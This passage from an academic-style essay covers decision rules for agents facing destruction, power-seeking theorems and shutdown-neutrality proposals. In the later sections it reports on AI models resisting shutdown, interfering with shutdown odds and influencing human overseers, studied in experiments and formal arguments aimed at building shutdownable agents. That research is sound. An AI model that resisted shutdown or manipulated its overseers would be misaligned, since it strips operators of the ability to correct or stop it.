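Dividing the sum by the number of surviving branches stops the doubling, but an irrelevant coin can still change the agent's choice if it appears in only some of the branches. Suppose a gamble on a fair coin gives a total of 30 for heads and 6 for tails. The average is 18, so the agent prefers the safe road. If the agent will also watch an irrelevant coin flip after heads, there are three branches, worth 30, 30 and 6. The average is now 22, so the agent prefers the gamble.

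### How many branches are there?

Wallace's *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005) uses a similar example to argue that equal counting leads to a contradiction. The paper is unpublished, and Wallace warns that he may no longer endorse it. Wallace and others, beginning with the physicist David Deutsch, argue that a rational agent in Everett's universe must treat the quantum weights as probabilities.

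In the simplest universe Wallace considers, the branches have no weights. An atom decays in one branch and not in the other, and the agent chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if the atom decays and one that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. The payment process then erases every trace of which bet the agent made and whether the atom decayed. Both bets leave one branch with the money and one without, so an agent that cares only about the money must be indifferent between them and therefore count the two branches equally.

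Suppose someone tosses a coin and, only if it lands heads, tosses another. The first toss creates two branches, so heads counts for 1/2. A single three-way event could produce the same three results, and heads would then count for 2/3 because it occurs in two of them. Once the traces are gone, the two cases are identical, so a bet on heads should be worth the same in both. The agent cannot give heads these different weights and also value the bet equally.

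The contradiction disappears if each branch has a weight and the weights of the branches it splits into add up to its own weight. The argument from erasure then shows only that branches with equal weights should count equally.

Wallace's main objection is that quantum mechanics provides no definite number of branches. Branches form through decoherence, in which a system's interactions with its surroundings stop the alternatives from interfering with each other. We can describe the result coarsely, by whether a cat is alive, or more finely, by where its particles are. Each refinement divides the branches further. Eventually the branch description breaks down, but not at any exact point, so no finest description gives the true number. The weights don't have this problem, because when a branch is divided, the weights of its parts add up to the original weight.

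The same objection applies to ordinary decision trees. Dividing the lucky history of the risky road into one where it rains and one where it doesn't would raise the unweighted sum from 30 to 60. Counting only the histories that the agent can tell apart would give a definite number for a machine with a fixed set of possible percepts, but giving the machine a sharper camera would then multiply the value of its life.

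Even where the number of branches is well defined, Wallace doubts that anyone could use it. An agent would have to track every radioactive decay around it and predict all the branching that would follow its choice until the end of the universe. He compares this to wanting to date someone whose body contains a prime number of atoms.

Price replies that rational agents need not use the weights either. He imagines losing a leg to a shark and learning that surgeons can replace it only by creating a copy of him who wakes up with no legs. He would be reluctant to agree, and just as reluctant if the copy were in a branch with very low weight. An agent might therefore refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum. This seems reasonable, but it does not justify adding up utility across branches, because an agent can apply the minimum to every successor without counting them.

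Some people also want variety across branches. Wallace discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone would rather be a physicist than a musician, but would most like to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. Wallace doesn't share this preference, but several rules for choosing actions reward variety, and they measure it without counting every branch.

### The logarithm of a sum of exponentials

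Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of options:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Entropy is 0 if one option is certain, and ln k if there are k equally likely options. In entropy-regularised planning, the agent can choose its actions at random. At each step it earns its usual reward plus α times the entropy of its choice, where α sets how much weight the entropy gets. Researchers often add this term to help agents learn.

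Let Q(a) be the reward for action a plus the expected value of everything that follows. The highest value the agent can achieve is

V = α · ln Σ exp(Q(a)/α), summed over the available actions

It does this by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). As α approaches 0, V approaches the highest Q, and the agent nearly always takes the best action. Q is 16.5 for the risky road and 20 for the other, so the agent takes the risky road about 3 per cent of the time if α is 1 and about 41 per cent if α is 10.

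This kind of agent can avoid destruction even without any reward for living. Suppose all rewards are zero, α is 1, and the agent has two actions. One destroys it and has a value of 0. The other leads to ten further steps, each with two harmless actions. Each of these steps adds ln 2, so the safe action is worth 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. The probability of the fatal action is

exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(10 ln 2)] = 1/(1 + 2^10) = 1/1,025

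The agent is in effect choosing at random from 1,025 complete paths, only one of which ends immediately.

Watching an irrelevant coin doesn't change these values, because the agent averages over random events instead of adding them up. It also accounts for its chance of survival. If both roads offered two harmless actions at each of stages two to ten, and rewards were still zero, the safe road would be worth 9 ln 2 and the risky road half as much. The agent would take the risky road about 4 per cent of the time.

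The rule still depends on how finely we describe the agent's actions. If the agent could destroy itself by pressing any of 1,024 different buttons, there would be as many fatal paths as safe ones, and it would press one of the buttons half the time. The rule also protects the agent poorly when a fatal action is always available. If each of the eleven steps offers one fatal and one safe action, there are twelve paths and the agent survives on only one of them, so its chance of reaching the end is 1/12.

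### Empowerment and causal entropic forces

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and its later sensor readings, which is the most information that its choice of actions could convey to its own sensors:

empowerment = max [H(readings) − H(readings given actions)]

The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. A coin that the agent cannot influence adds the same amount to both terms, so it doesn't change the agent's empowerment. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. Ten steps with two actions each give at most ten bits, which happens when every sequence leads to a different sensor state. A destroyed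 agent has zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, because it can no longer affect anything.

An agent driven by empowerment usually looks at the states it could reach next and moves to the one with the most empowerment. Its choice depends on which sensors the designer includes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that if the calculation covers only location sensors, the agent seeks influence over its future location and nothing else. The choice also depends on how finely the sensors distinguish states. When readings vary continuously, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensors to keep the capacity finite, and the amount of noise determines which differences between readings count.

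In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could come from a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures. They measured these futures by causal path entropy, which *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes as the diversity of options available within a time horizon τ. The force is

F = T · ∇S(X, τ)

where S is the path entropy from state X and T sets the strength of the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) gives a simpler version, in which every future path is equally likely, so the system moves to each new state in proportion to the number of paths it opens up. In the ten-step example, this again makes the safe action 1,024 times as likely as the fatal one. A destroyed agent scores lowest because only one path remains.

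In a well-known simulation, the force moves a cart to keep a pole balanced upright on it. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the upright position leaves the most choices open. *Comment* (2013) disputes this explanation, arguing that if time passes in discrete steps and the random noise is the same in every state, every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. The reported behaviour could then come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls of the simulation. If this is right, the force steers an agent away from danger only where the designer has set a boundary.

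### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to go through as many different sequences of actions and states as possible. Their agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [α · H(action) + β · H(next state)]

where γ is a discount factor below 1. Entropy follows from a few conditions on how to measure the space a path occupies. Less probable paths must count for more, the measure must be smooth, and the occupancy of a two-step path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Probabilities multiply along a path while occupancies add, so each path must count in proportion to −ln p.

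A dead agent has only one action, staying where it is, and its next state is certain, so both entropies are 0 at every later step. Because entropy is never negative, no state can score lower than death, and the agent therefore tends to avoid dying. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this behaviour a survival instinct.

In their first simulation, an agent moves between four rooms of 25 squares each, with food in one corner of each room. It loses a unit of energy per step, can store up to 100, and dies when it runs out. With β set to 0, the agent explored all four rooms over 50,000 steps but headed straight for food when its energy was low. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent to stay alive, with a tiny bonus for food, and made it act randomly 45 per cent of the time so that both agents survived about equally long. It spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent that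 always moved randomly died before exploring much.

The same pattern appeared when a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. An agent rewarded only for staying alive lured the cat clockwise around an obstacle in up to 90 per cent of its circuits, while the maximum occupancy agent went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned without any reward to stay upright and walk around.

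If β is above 0, random events have value in themselves, so the problem of the irrelevant coin returns. With α and β both at 1, an agent is twice as likely to choose an action that leads at random to one of two states with identical futures as an action that leads to a single such state. In a version of the cart and pole where the controls were unreliable on one side, agents with a higher β spent more time on that side, which in some settings shortened their lives considerably.

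In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) tested an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. The agent had to visit a source to find out whether it was full. They compared it with an empowerment agent that looked five steps ahead, which was not far enough to reach from one source to the other. The empowerment agent stayed near a single source.

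They also tested active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reach preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. The least random active inference agent survived for 4,883 steps on average, against 539 for the most random, but spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source. The maximum occupancy agent lived about as long as one of the more random active inference agents, but it made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 3.8, and spent 26 per cent of its time on food, compared with 41 per cent. The maximum occupancy principle therefore keeps an agent alive but gives up some safety for variety, so it does not maximise survival.

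### A reason to survive or an assumption

A maximum occupancy agent follows a discounted version of the expected-total rule. Its utility at each stage is an entropy, which is zero when the agent has only one thing to do. Like an AIXI agent with non-negative rewards, it avoids certain death because destruction has the lowest possible utility.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues test a measure with a different zero point. It subtracts the highest action entropy possible at each step, which is ln k with k actions, from the agent's action entropy at that step. A living agent that chooses evenly among nine actions then scores ln 9 − ln 9 = 0, and a dead agent with a single action scores ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. In the simulation, an agent using this measure moved at random and soon died. The researchers reject the measure because it doesn't favor states with more actions. That is a good reason within their theory,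 but it assumes that having more actions is better.

The comparison with active inference shows how much the designer decides. In that theory, no step of life has a cost below zero, and the designer also sets a price for dying. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three prices, each of which implies a probability of being dead in the agent's preferred distribution of states:

| Price of dying | Implied preference for being dead | Behaviour |
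|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Prefers to starve |
| 100 | 0.37 | Survives and explores |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Lives long but explores little |

The differences nearly vanished for agents that acted almost without randomness. Only the highest setting was consistent with the rest of the model, but the researchers used 100 because it let agents both survive and explore. They also cite Alex Kiefer, who argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) that the two theories differ mainly in whether the constraint that keeps the agent alive is explicit or implicit.

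The implicit constraint depends on treating death as a state that never changes. If a robot falls off a cliff, its remains can roll, rust and scatter in many different ways. A rule that counted any variety in the world would include these outcomes, so the modeller has to decide that variety stops mattering once the agent is destroyed.

Options can also be valuable as a means to something else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program for the board game Othello that learned to keep many moves available for itself and few for its opponent. Valuing options in this way gives an agent a reason to survive, but only if it has a separate utility function that makes some of its options worth having. Researchers who work on power-seeking study how many utility functions have this effect.

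A defender could reply that these rules describe how agents behave, not what they have reason to value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present their principle as a theory of behaviour, and a theory of why animals explore need not show that exploring is good for them. Their simulated agents move in ways that look playful and purposeful, although the paper does not compare these movements with measurements of real animals. The reply is fair, but it means that the principle is no guide for an agent deciding whether to risk its life.

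As advice, it fails when an agent has many possible futures and all of them are bad. Suppose each of the ten further steps in the earlier example has a utility of −5. There are still 1,024 ways to live through them, so an agent that considers only entropy chooses destruction with probability 1/1,025. An agent following the expected-total rule chooses destruction, because 0 is better than −50. Considering only entropy can also undervalue a good life with few options. A life of ten excellent stages with only one available action at each has an entropy of 0, so the entropy agent is indifferent between that life and immediate destruction.

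Including utility along with entropy helps only if α is small enough. When α is 1, the ten bad steps are worth −50 + 6.9 = −43.1, and the agent almost always chooses destruction. When α is 10, they are worth −50 + 69.3 = 19.3, and it chooses to live about 87 per cent of the time. Having two actions instead of one increases the value of each step by as much as 0.69α, so α affects the agent's choices in much the same way as the constant economists add for being alive.

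## Judging whole histories instead of adding stages

An agent can also assign a utility directly to each complete history, without adding or averaging over stages. *Aggregating utility across time* settles on this approach after finding fault with both sums and averages. The utility of a sequence then measures how much the agent prefers it to other sequences at the time of its first choice, not how much the agent will like each stage when it gets there.

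The essay treats a whole game of chess as the outcome because a player may care how she wins. For example, she might prefer a game in which she surprised her opponent on move 38. The essay first considers a simpler view from philosophy and economics, on which only the final result, such as a win or a loss, has a utility.

The two roads have three possible histories between them. Suppose the agent ranks the lucky history on the risky road highest and the unlucky one lowest, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of the safe road is then the chance of survival on the risky road at which the agent would find the two roads equally good. The risky road's utility is its actual chance of survival, 0.5. If the safe road's utility is 0.9, the agent takes the safe road. If it is 0.4, the agent takes the risky road, and either choice follows the rule correctly.

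### More freedom, less guidance

An agent that judges whole histories can prefer ten excellent stages to any number of barely tolerable ones. It also needs no zero point, because adding the same number to every history's utility leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It must still decide whether nine more stages are worth having, but it does so in ranking the histories, and the answer can differ from one life to another. An agent that sums stage utilities decides this for all histories at once by fixing a zero point.

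This freedom leaves the agent with very little guidance. If each stage can have one of three utilities, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible histories of ten stages. An agent that sums stage utilities can rank them all once it knows the three utilities, but an agent that values whole histories may need 59,049 separate numbers. It could also choose strange ones, such as higher utilities for lives with an odd number of good stages.

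Planning also becomes harder. An agent that adds up the values of the stages can work out the best way to continue from stage six once and use the answer however it got there. If the value of the later stages depends on the earlier ones, the agent may have to repeat the calculation for each of the 3^5 = 243 ways the first five stages could have gone. In practice, an agent would probably track only the few features of the past that matter to it, such as whether it has already had a holiday.

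Preferences can also change along the way, as Ulysses' do when he hears the sirens. According to the essay, only the agent's preferences at the first choice matter for that choice. The agent should predict its later self's choices as it would another person's and treat them as part of its circumstances, which makes every decision a single choice among histories.

The essay suggests a similar change to utilitarianism, giving moral value to entire lives instead of moments of well-being, but finds no such solution for beliefs. Suppose you never learn the result of the earlier coin toss, where heads means an early death and tails a life of ten stages. To maximize the total accuracy of your beliefs, you should wake up only 1/11 confident in heads, because a mistake would last ten times as long after tails. That is clearly wrong for a fair coin, but it is hard to see what it would mean to judge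 the accuracy of a whole life of beliefs without judging each one.

### Histories that continue without the agent

In the examples so far, a history ended when the agent was destroyed, but an agent that values whole histories can also count what happens afterwards. Suppose the agent on the two roads is carrying medicine to a village and cares only about whether it arrives. If the risky road passes the village at stage one, before the danger, the medicine arrives for certain and the agent loses no utility by being destroyed later. If the village is at stage ten and the agent is destroyed before reaching it, the medicine never arrives. If the agent is slow and its destruction would bring a faster replacement, it might even prefer to be destroyed.

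The agent's own stages could be the same in all three cases. For such an agent, the utility of destruction depends on what happens afterward in the rest of the world. By contrast, AIXI and agents that value their own range of actions count every stage after destruction as zero, whether or not the medicine arrives.

### When survival helps

An agent that doesn't value its own survival may still need to survive to get what it does value. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Tarsney examines the more general claim that survival and other forms of power are useful for most final goals.

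Tarsney represents complete ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must be symmetric, meaning that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It must also be regular, meaning it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions.

These assumptions favour survival only if survival gives the agent a choice. Suppose destruction leads to one outcome and a survivor on either road can choose among the same nine others. The safe road is then better unless destruction leads to the best of the ten outcomes. If we ignore ties, each outcome is equally likely to be best by symmetry, so 90 per cent of randomly drawn agents take the safe road. If survivors could reach only one outcome, 50 per cent would take it.

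An agent that cares about the world may also be able to choose what happens after it is destroyed. If it could arrange in advance for any of nine further outcomes, destruction and survival would offer the same number of options, and only half of the agents would take the safe road. Survival would offer more options again if a living agent could bring about those outcomes too.

Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Two options may give access to different outcomes, in which case we cannot say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. The usefulness of power is more informative for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

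### Swapping rewards

Other results concern agents that maximise reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, in which most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. The argument is simplest for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Such an agent goes to the state where it can collect the highest reward per step forever. Suppose there are five states it could stay in, one of which is shutdown.

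If an assignment of five different rewards makes shutdown the best of these states, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other state makes that other state the best. There are four such swaps, so four times as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown. Here the reward for shutdown can be anything, unlike in the models where it is always zero.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use a similar swap for agents that discount later rewards. They consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go to a state it can keep revisiting. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but receives the reward for the other state on every visit.

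Suppose shutdown has a reward of 5, the other state has a reward of 1, and repeated visits to the other state are worth three immediate visits after discounting. Shutdown is then better, 5 to 3, but swapping the two rewards makes the other state better, 15 to 1. The same swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that does not, and each additional state the agent can revisit allows another swap. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, it will probably avoid shutdown.

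The proof requires positive rewards. If shutdown has a reward of −2 and the other state −1, shutdown is better, with a total of −2 against −3. After the swap, shutdown is still better, with −1 against −6. An agent with negative rewards can therefore favour shutdown under both assignments, so the choice of zero point matters here too.

### Do real agents resemble random ones?

The strongest objection is to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of finding an unattended albino snake. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would leave the snake alone because you have learned not to steal. Adding more ways to misbehave, such as using the snake to frighten children, hardly makes you less likely to walk away. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems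 also apply what they have learned to new cases, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour new ones.

This is a good reason not to treat the theorem's probabilities as forecasts. It does not show that training makes agents accept shutdown, because that depends on what they learn. Tarsney's symmetric distribution represents complete ignorance of an agent's goals, so someone who already knows something about those goals has no reason to use it.

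Thorstad's other main objection is that agents have several goals. Money would help most of us get things we want, but most of us don't rob banks to get it, because we also care about other people and the law. Similarly, survival can help with one of an agent's goals while conflicting with another. Tarsney's model avoids part of this problem because each utility function ranks complete outcomes, taking all the agent's goals into account. But we can't learn from the model whether the goals that people actually give to agents usually include strong reasons against seeking power.

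Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave maths problems to thirteen AI language models. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models with clearer instructions. The models may therefore have avoided shutdown as a means of finishing their task, and giving them a clear reason to stop could be enough to change their behaviour.

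### A request to stop

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. Such an agent reliably prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and causes the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. One condition of the theorem is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

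Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when asked. An agent that values whole histories can have the same pattern of preferences, because a history in which it ignores a request can be worse than one in which it was never asked.

A shutdown request also gives the agent information about the risk of continuing. Suppose an agent thinks continuing has a 99.9 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing has an expected utility of about 19, so it is better than shutting down, which is worth 0. The operator then urgently asks the agent to stop, and the agent raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 5 per cent. The expected utility of continuing is now 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31, so the agent shuts down.

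This works only if the agent considers the disaster bad and trusts the operator's judgement. Thorstad accepts that a completely indifferent agent would have no reason to comply, but thinks those who expect such indifference need to argue for it separately. This reply is hard to rely on because the off button is most needed when the agent's goals have gone wrong.

### Preferences only between histories of equal length

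Thornley's own proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is meant to work even if the agent has bad goals. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. The length of a history is the time until the agent is shut down.

Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Suppose an agent prefers one stage of 3 to one stage of 2, but chooses at random between either of these and ten stages of 2. It can't regard the ten stages as exactly as good as both single stages, because it prefers one of them to the other. Its preferences therefore have gaps, which violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that an agent can compare any two options.

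An agent can rarely be certain when it will be shut down, so it chooses between lotteries over histories. Thornley extends POST to these lotteries by adding conditions that we could expect a competent agent to meet. The agent has preferences only between lotteries whose histories have the same set of possible lengths. It also won't give anything up to shift probability between things it has no preference between, just as you wouldn't bribe someone to rig a wheel that picks your ice cream if you had no preference among the flavours.

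Together, these conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality. Suppose two options have the same possible lengths, and the first is at least as good as the second given each length and better given at least one. The agent then always chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. It therefore never accepts a worse result at every length to make a long life more likely.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better given a short life and the other given a long one. For these, Thornley adds that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that utilities at different lengths have a common scale, that its preferences are transitive, and that they meet a weak version of independence. The result is a stronger rule called Neutrality+, which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable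 Agents*, state for options X and Y with the same finite set of possible lengths. The agent chooses X over Y if

Σ u(X given length l) > Σ u(Y given length l), summed over the possible lengths

The proof moves utility from one length to another. Suppose X is worth 1 given a short life and 9 given a long one, while Y is worth 3 and 4. By Neutrality, X is better than an option worth 0.9 and 8.9 whose two lengths are equally likely. Because of the common scale, the agent is indifferent between that option and one worth 3.9 and 5.9, also with equally likely lengths. That second option is worth more than Y given either length, so it is better than Y by Neutrality, and X is better than Y by transitivity.

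Choosing the scale differently can give some lengths more weight than others. The agent then acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot change its chance of being shut down at any given time.

### The two roads again

In the original example, the safe road always lasts ten stages, while the risky road may last only one. The two roads have different sets of possible lengths, so a POST agent has no preference between them and chooses at random. To apply Neutrality, suppose that the safe road also has a 1 per cent chance of ending after the first stage, and that the danger on each road is being shut down.

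| Road | Chance of ending at stage one | Total if it ends at stage one | Total if it ends at stage ten | Sum over lengths | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.01 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 19.82 |
| Risky | 0.5 | 3 | 30 | 33 | 16.5 |

The risky road is better given either length, so the agent takes it. If the road's chance of ending early rose to 99.9 per cent, its expected total would fall to about 3.03, but the agent would still take it. The choice doesn't depend on the zero point, because subtracting c from every stage lowers both sums by 11c.

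The survivor-conditional rule leads to the same choice, but Neutrality+ also counts the history that ends early. If the unlucky history's single stage had a utility of −1,000, the risky road's sum would be −970, and the agent would take the safe road.

The agent's indifference also applies only to shutdown, which Thornley suggests defining as the receipt of a specific signal. A rockfall that destroys the agent sends no signal, so it doesn't count as changing the length of the history. If the danger on both roads were a rockfall, the agent would compare expected totals of 19.82 and 16.5 and take the safe road. So a robot could look out for traffic and still let its operator turn it off.

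Ignoring the probability of each length of life doesn't always stop an agent from interfering with shutdown. In a case that Thornley adapts from earlier work, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of a long life worth 2, a 40 per cent chance of an early shutdown worth 2, and a 10 per cent chance of a long life worth 5. It can build a robot that swaps the last two probabilities. An early shutdown is worth 2 either way, but the average value of a long life rises from 2.5 to about 3.33, because a long life is now more likely to be one worth 5. The agent therefore builds the robot.

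Thornley replies that building the robot would use up resources. If this lowered utility by 1 in every outcome, the sum would be 3.33 with the robot and 4.5 without it, so the agent wouldn't build it. But the loss has to exceed about 0.42 to stop the agent from building it. Thornley also expects agents to use the method that takes the fewest resources, which would usually be easy for people to notice. That seems likely for a simple agent, but less certain for one that can interfere unseen with few resources.

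### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents towards this pattern in gridworlds, which are small mazes of squares. An agent collects coins until its time runs out, and it can step on a button that delays shutdown. In their main example, the agent has four steps by default and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it has eight steps and can reach a coin worth 3.

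The agent plays the same maze many times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward for a coin of value c on attempt i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the greatest coin value the agent could collect in an attempt of that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m removes the advantage longer attempts would get from offering more coins.

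The other factor discourages repetition. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the first four attempts were all long. On the fifth attempt, the factor is 0.9² = 0.81 for another long attempt and 0.9^(−2), about 1.23, for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier attempts, so it can't deliberately alternate, and its best option is to choose each length half the time. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward over more than one attempt chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

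They measure neutrality and usefulness separately. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of the agent's choice of length, so an even choice between two lengths scores 1. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 attempts in their mazes, the agents had learned to be both useful and neutral.

The researchers tested those agents in the same mazes they had trained in. Cullen and colleagues instead trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 variants of designs the networks had not seen. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared the new reward with an ordinary reward for coins. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices.

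| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

The gain in usefulness was unexpected. The ordinary agents did better on the training mazes but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting more randomly kept the other agents from relying too much on details of the training mazes.

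These results show that agents can learn to choose at random how long they run when they know what each choice leads to. They don't show that the agents will leave shutdown alone when it is uncertain, as Neutrality requires. In one early test with 100 prompts, the language model could gain more reward by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary version influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the neutral version 47 per cent. This is a large drop, but we would expect about the same rate from a model that had only learned to choose at random.

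A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a better test on two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one prompt, the model is writing a speech and has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can lower the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, although the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late. An agent that maximises its expected score would interfere, but a neutral agent would not.

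| Model | Mean probability of interfering, before and after training | Share of prompts where interfering was most likely, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 → 0.297 | 0.594 → 0.006 |
| Llama | 0.418 → 0.227 | 0.530 → 0.000 |

Qwen went past 0.5 and Llama moved further away from it, whereas randomness alone would have moved both models towards it. The training therefore carried over to a kind of choice that the models had not practised. But a fully neutral agent would never interfere, and Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it picked answers according to their probabilities. The prompts also test only Neutrality, where one option is better given every length, and not the trade-offs between lengths that Neutrality+ is supposed to settle.

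### The price of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this training makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should not pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each possible lifespan without considering that it could do more good by living longer.

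How much a neutral agent loses depends on the situation. In one of the mazes of Cullen and colleagues, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in the short version or one worth 4 in the long version. An ordinary agent collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Thorstad is right that the loss has no upper limit in coins, but an agent that chooses evenly between two lengths still gets at least half of what it could have had. The risky road is a much worse case for neutrality, because the agent could end up with an expected total of about 3.03 instead of 19.82.

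Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning. Thornley's defence is that outside the mazes, neutral agents can still plan for the future. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. Neutrality+ gives the first a sum of 1 + 1 = 2 and the second a sum of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The loss is therefore limited to decisions that affect when the agent is shut down. But these include many ordinary decisions, since an agent that does something its operator dislikes is more likely to be turned off.

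Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless in this way. In one of his examples, an agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, although theft will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. He replies that the agent will at least allow the shutdown, so its operators can retrain it to dislike stealing. In the two-road example, they could make the agent cautious by lowering the utility of every history on the risky road by more than 5.5. The agent would then avoid that road even if someone removed the danger, because the penalty applies whether or not the agent risks being shut down there.

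## The value of information when learning can be fatal

So far the agent has known the odds on each road. If it doesn't know them, it can often find out before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well. His proof assumes that looking doesn't change the world, which is false if looking can kill the agent.

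### Good's theorem

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, describes a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so you would lose 50 cents on average and should not bet. But suppose you first hear an accurate weather forecast. One horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. After the forecast, betting on the favourite gains 25 cents on average, so the forecast is worth 25 cents.

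For the general proof, suppose an agent must choose one of several acts A_j without knowing which state K_i the world is in. It can first run a free experiment with possible results e_k. Let

g(k, j) = Σ Pr(K_i) · Pr(e_k | K_i) · U(A_j, K_i), summed over the states

This is the part of act A_j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is e_k. By Bayes' theorem, it equals the probability of e_k times the expected utility of A_j given e_k. After seeing e_k, the agent therefore picks the act with the highest g(k, j). The two options have these values:

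Choosing now: max over acts of [Σ g(k, j), summed over results]

Looking first: Σ [max over acts of g(k, j)], summed over results

An agent that chooses now must use the same act for every result. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each result, which is at least as good for that result as the act it would have chosen without looking. Looking first is therefore worth at least as much in total as choosing now, and the two are equal only if a single act is best for every result.

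Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar results back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper on repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies three assumptions in the proof:

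- The agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities for the states that do not depend on its act.
- Running the experiment does not change the state or the acts available afterwards.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best act.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a technical condition, that the agent's starting probabilities are countably additive and sum to one.

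### How free information can do harm

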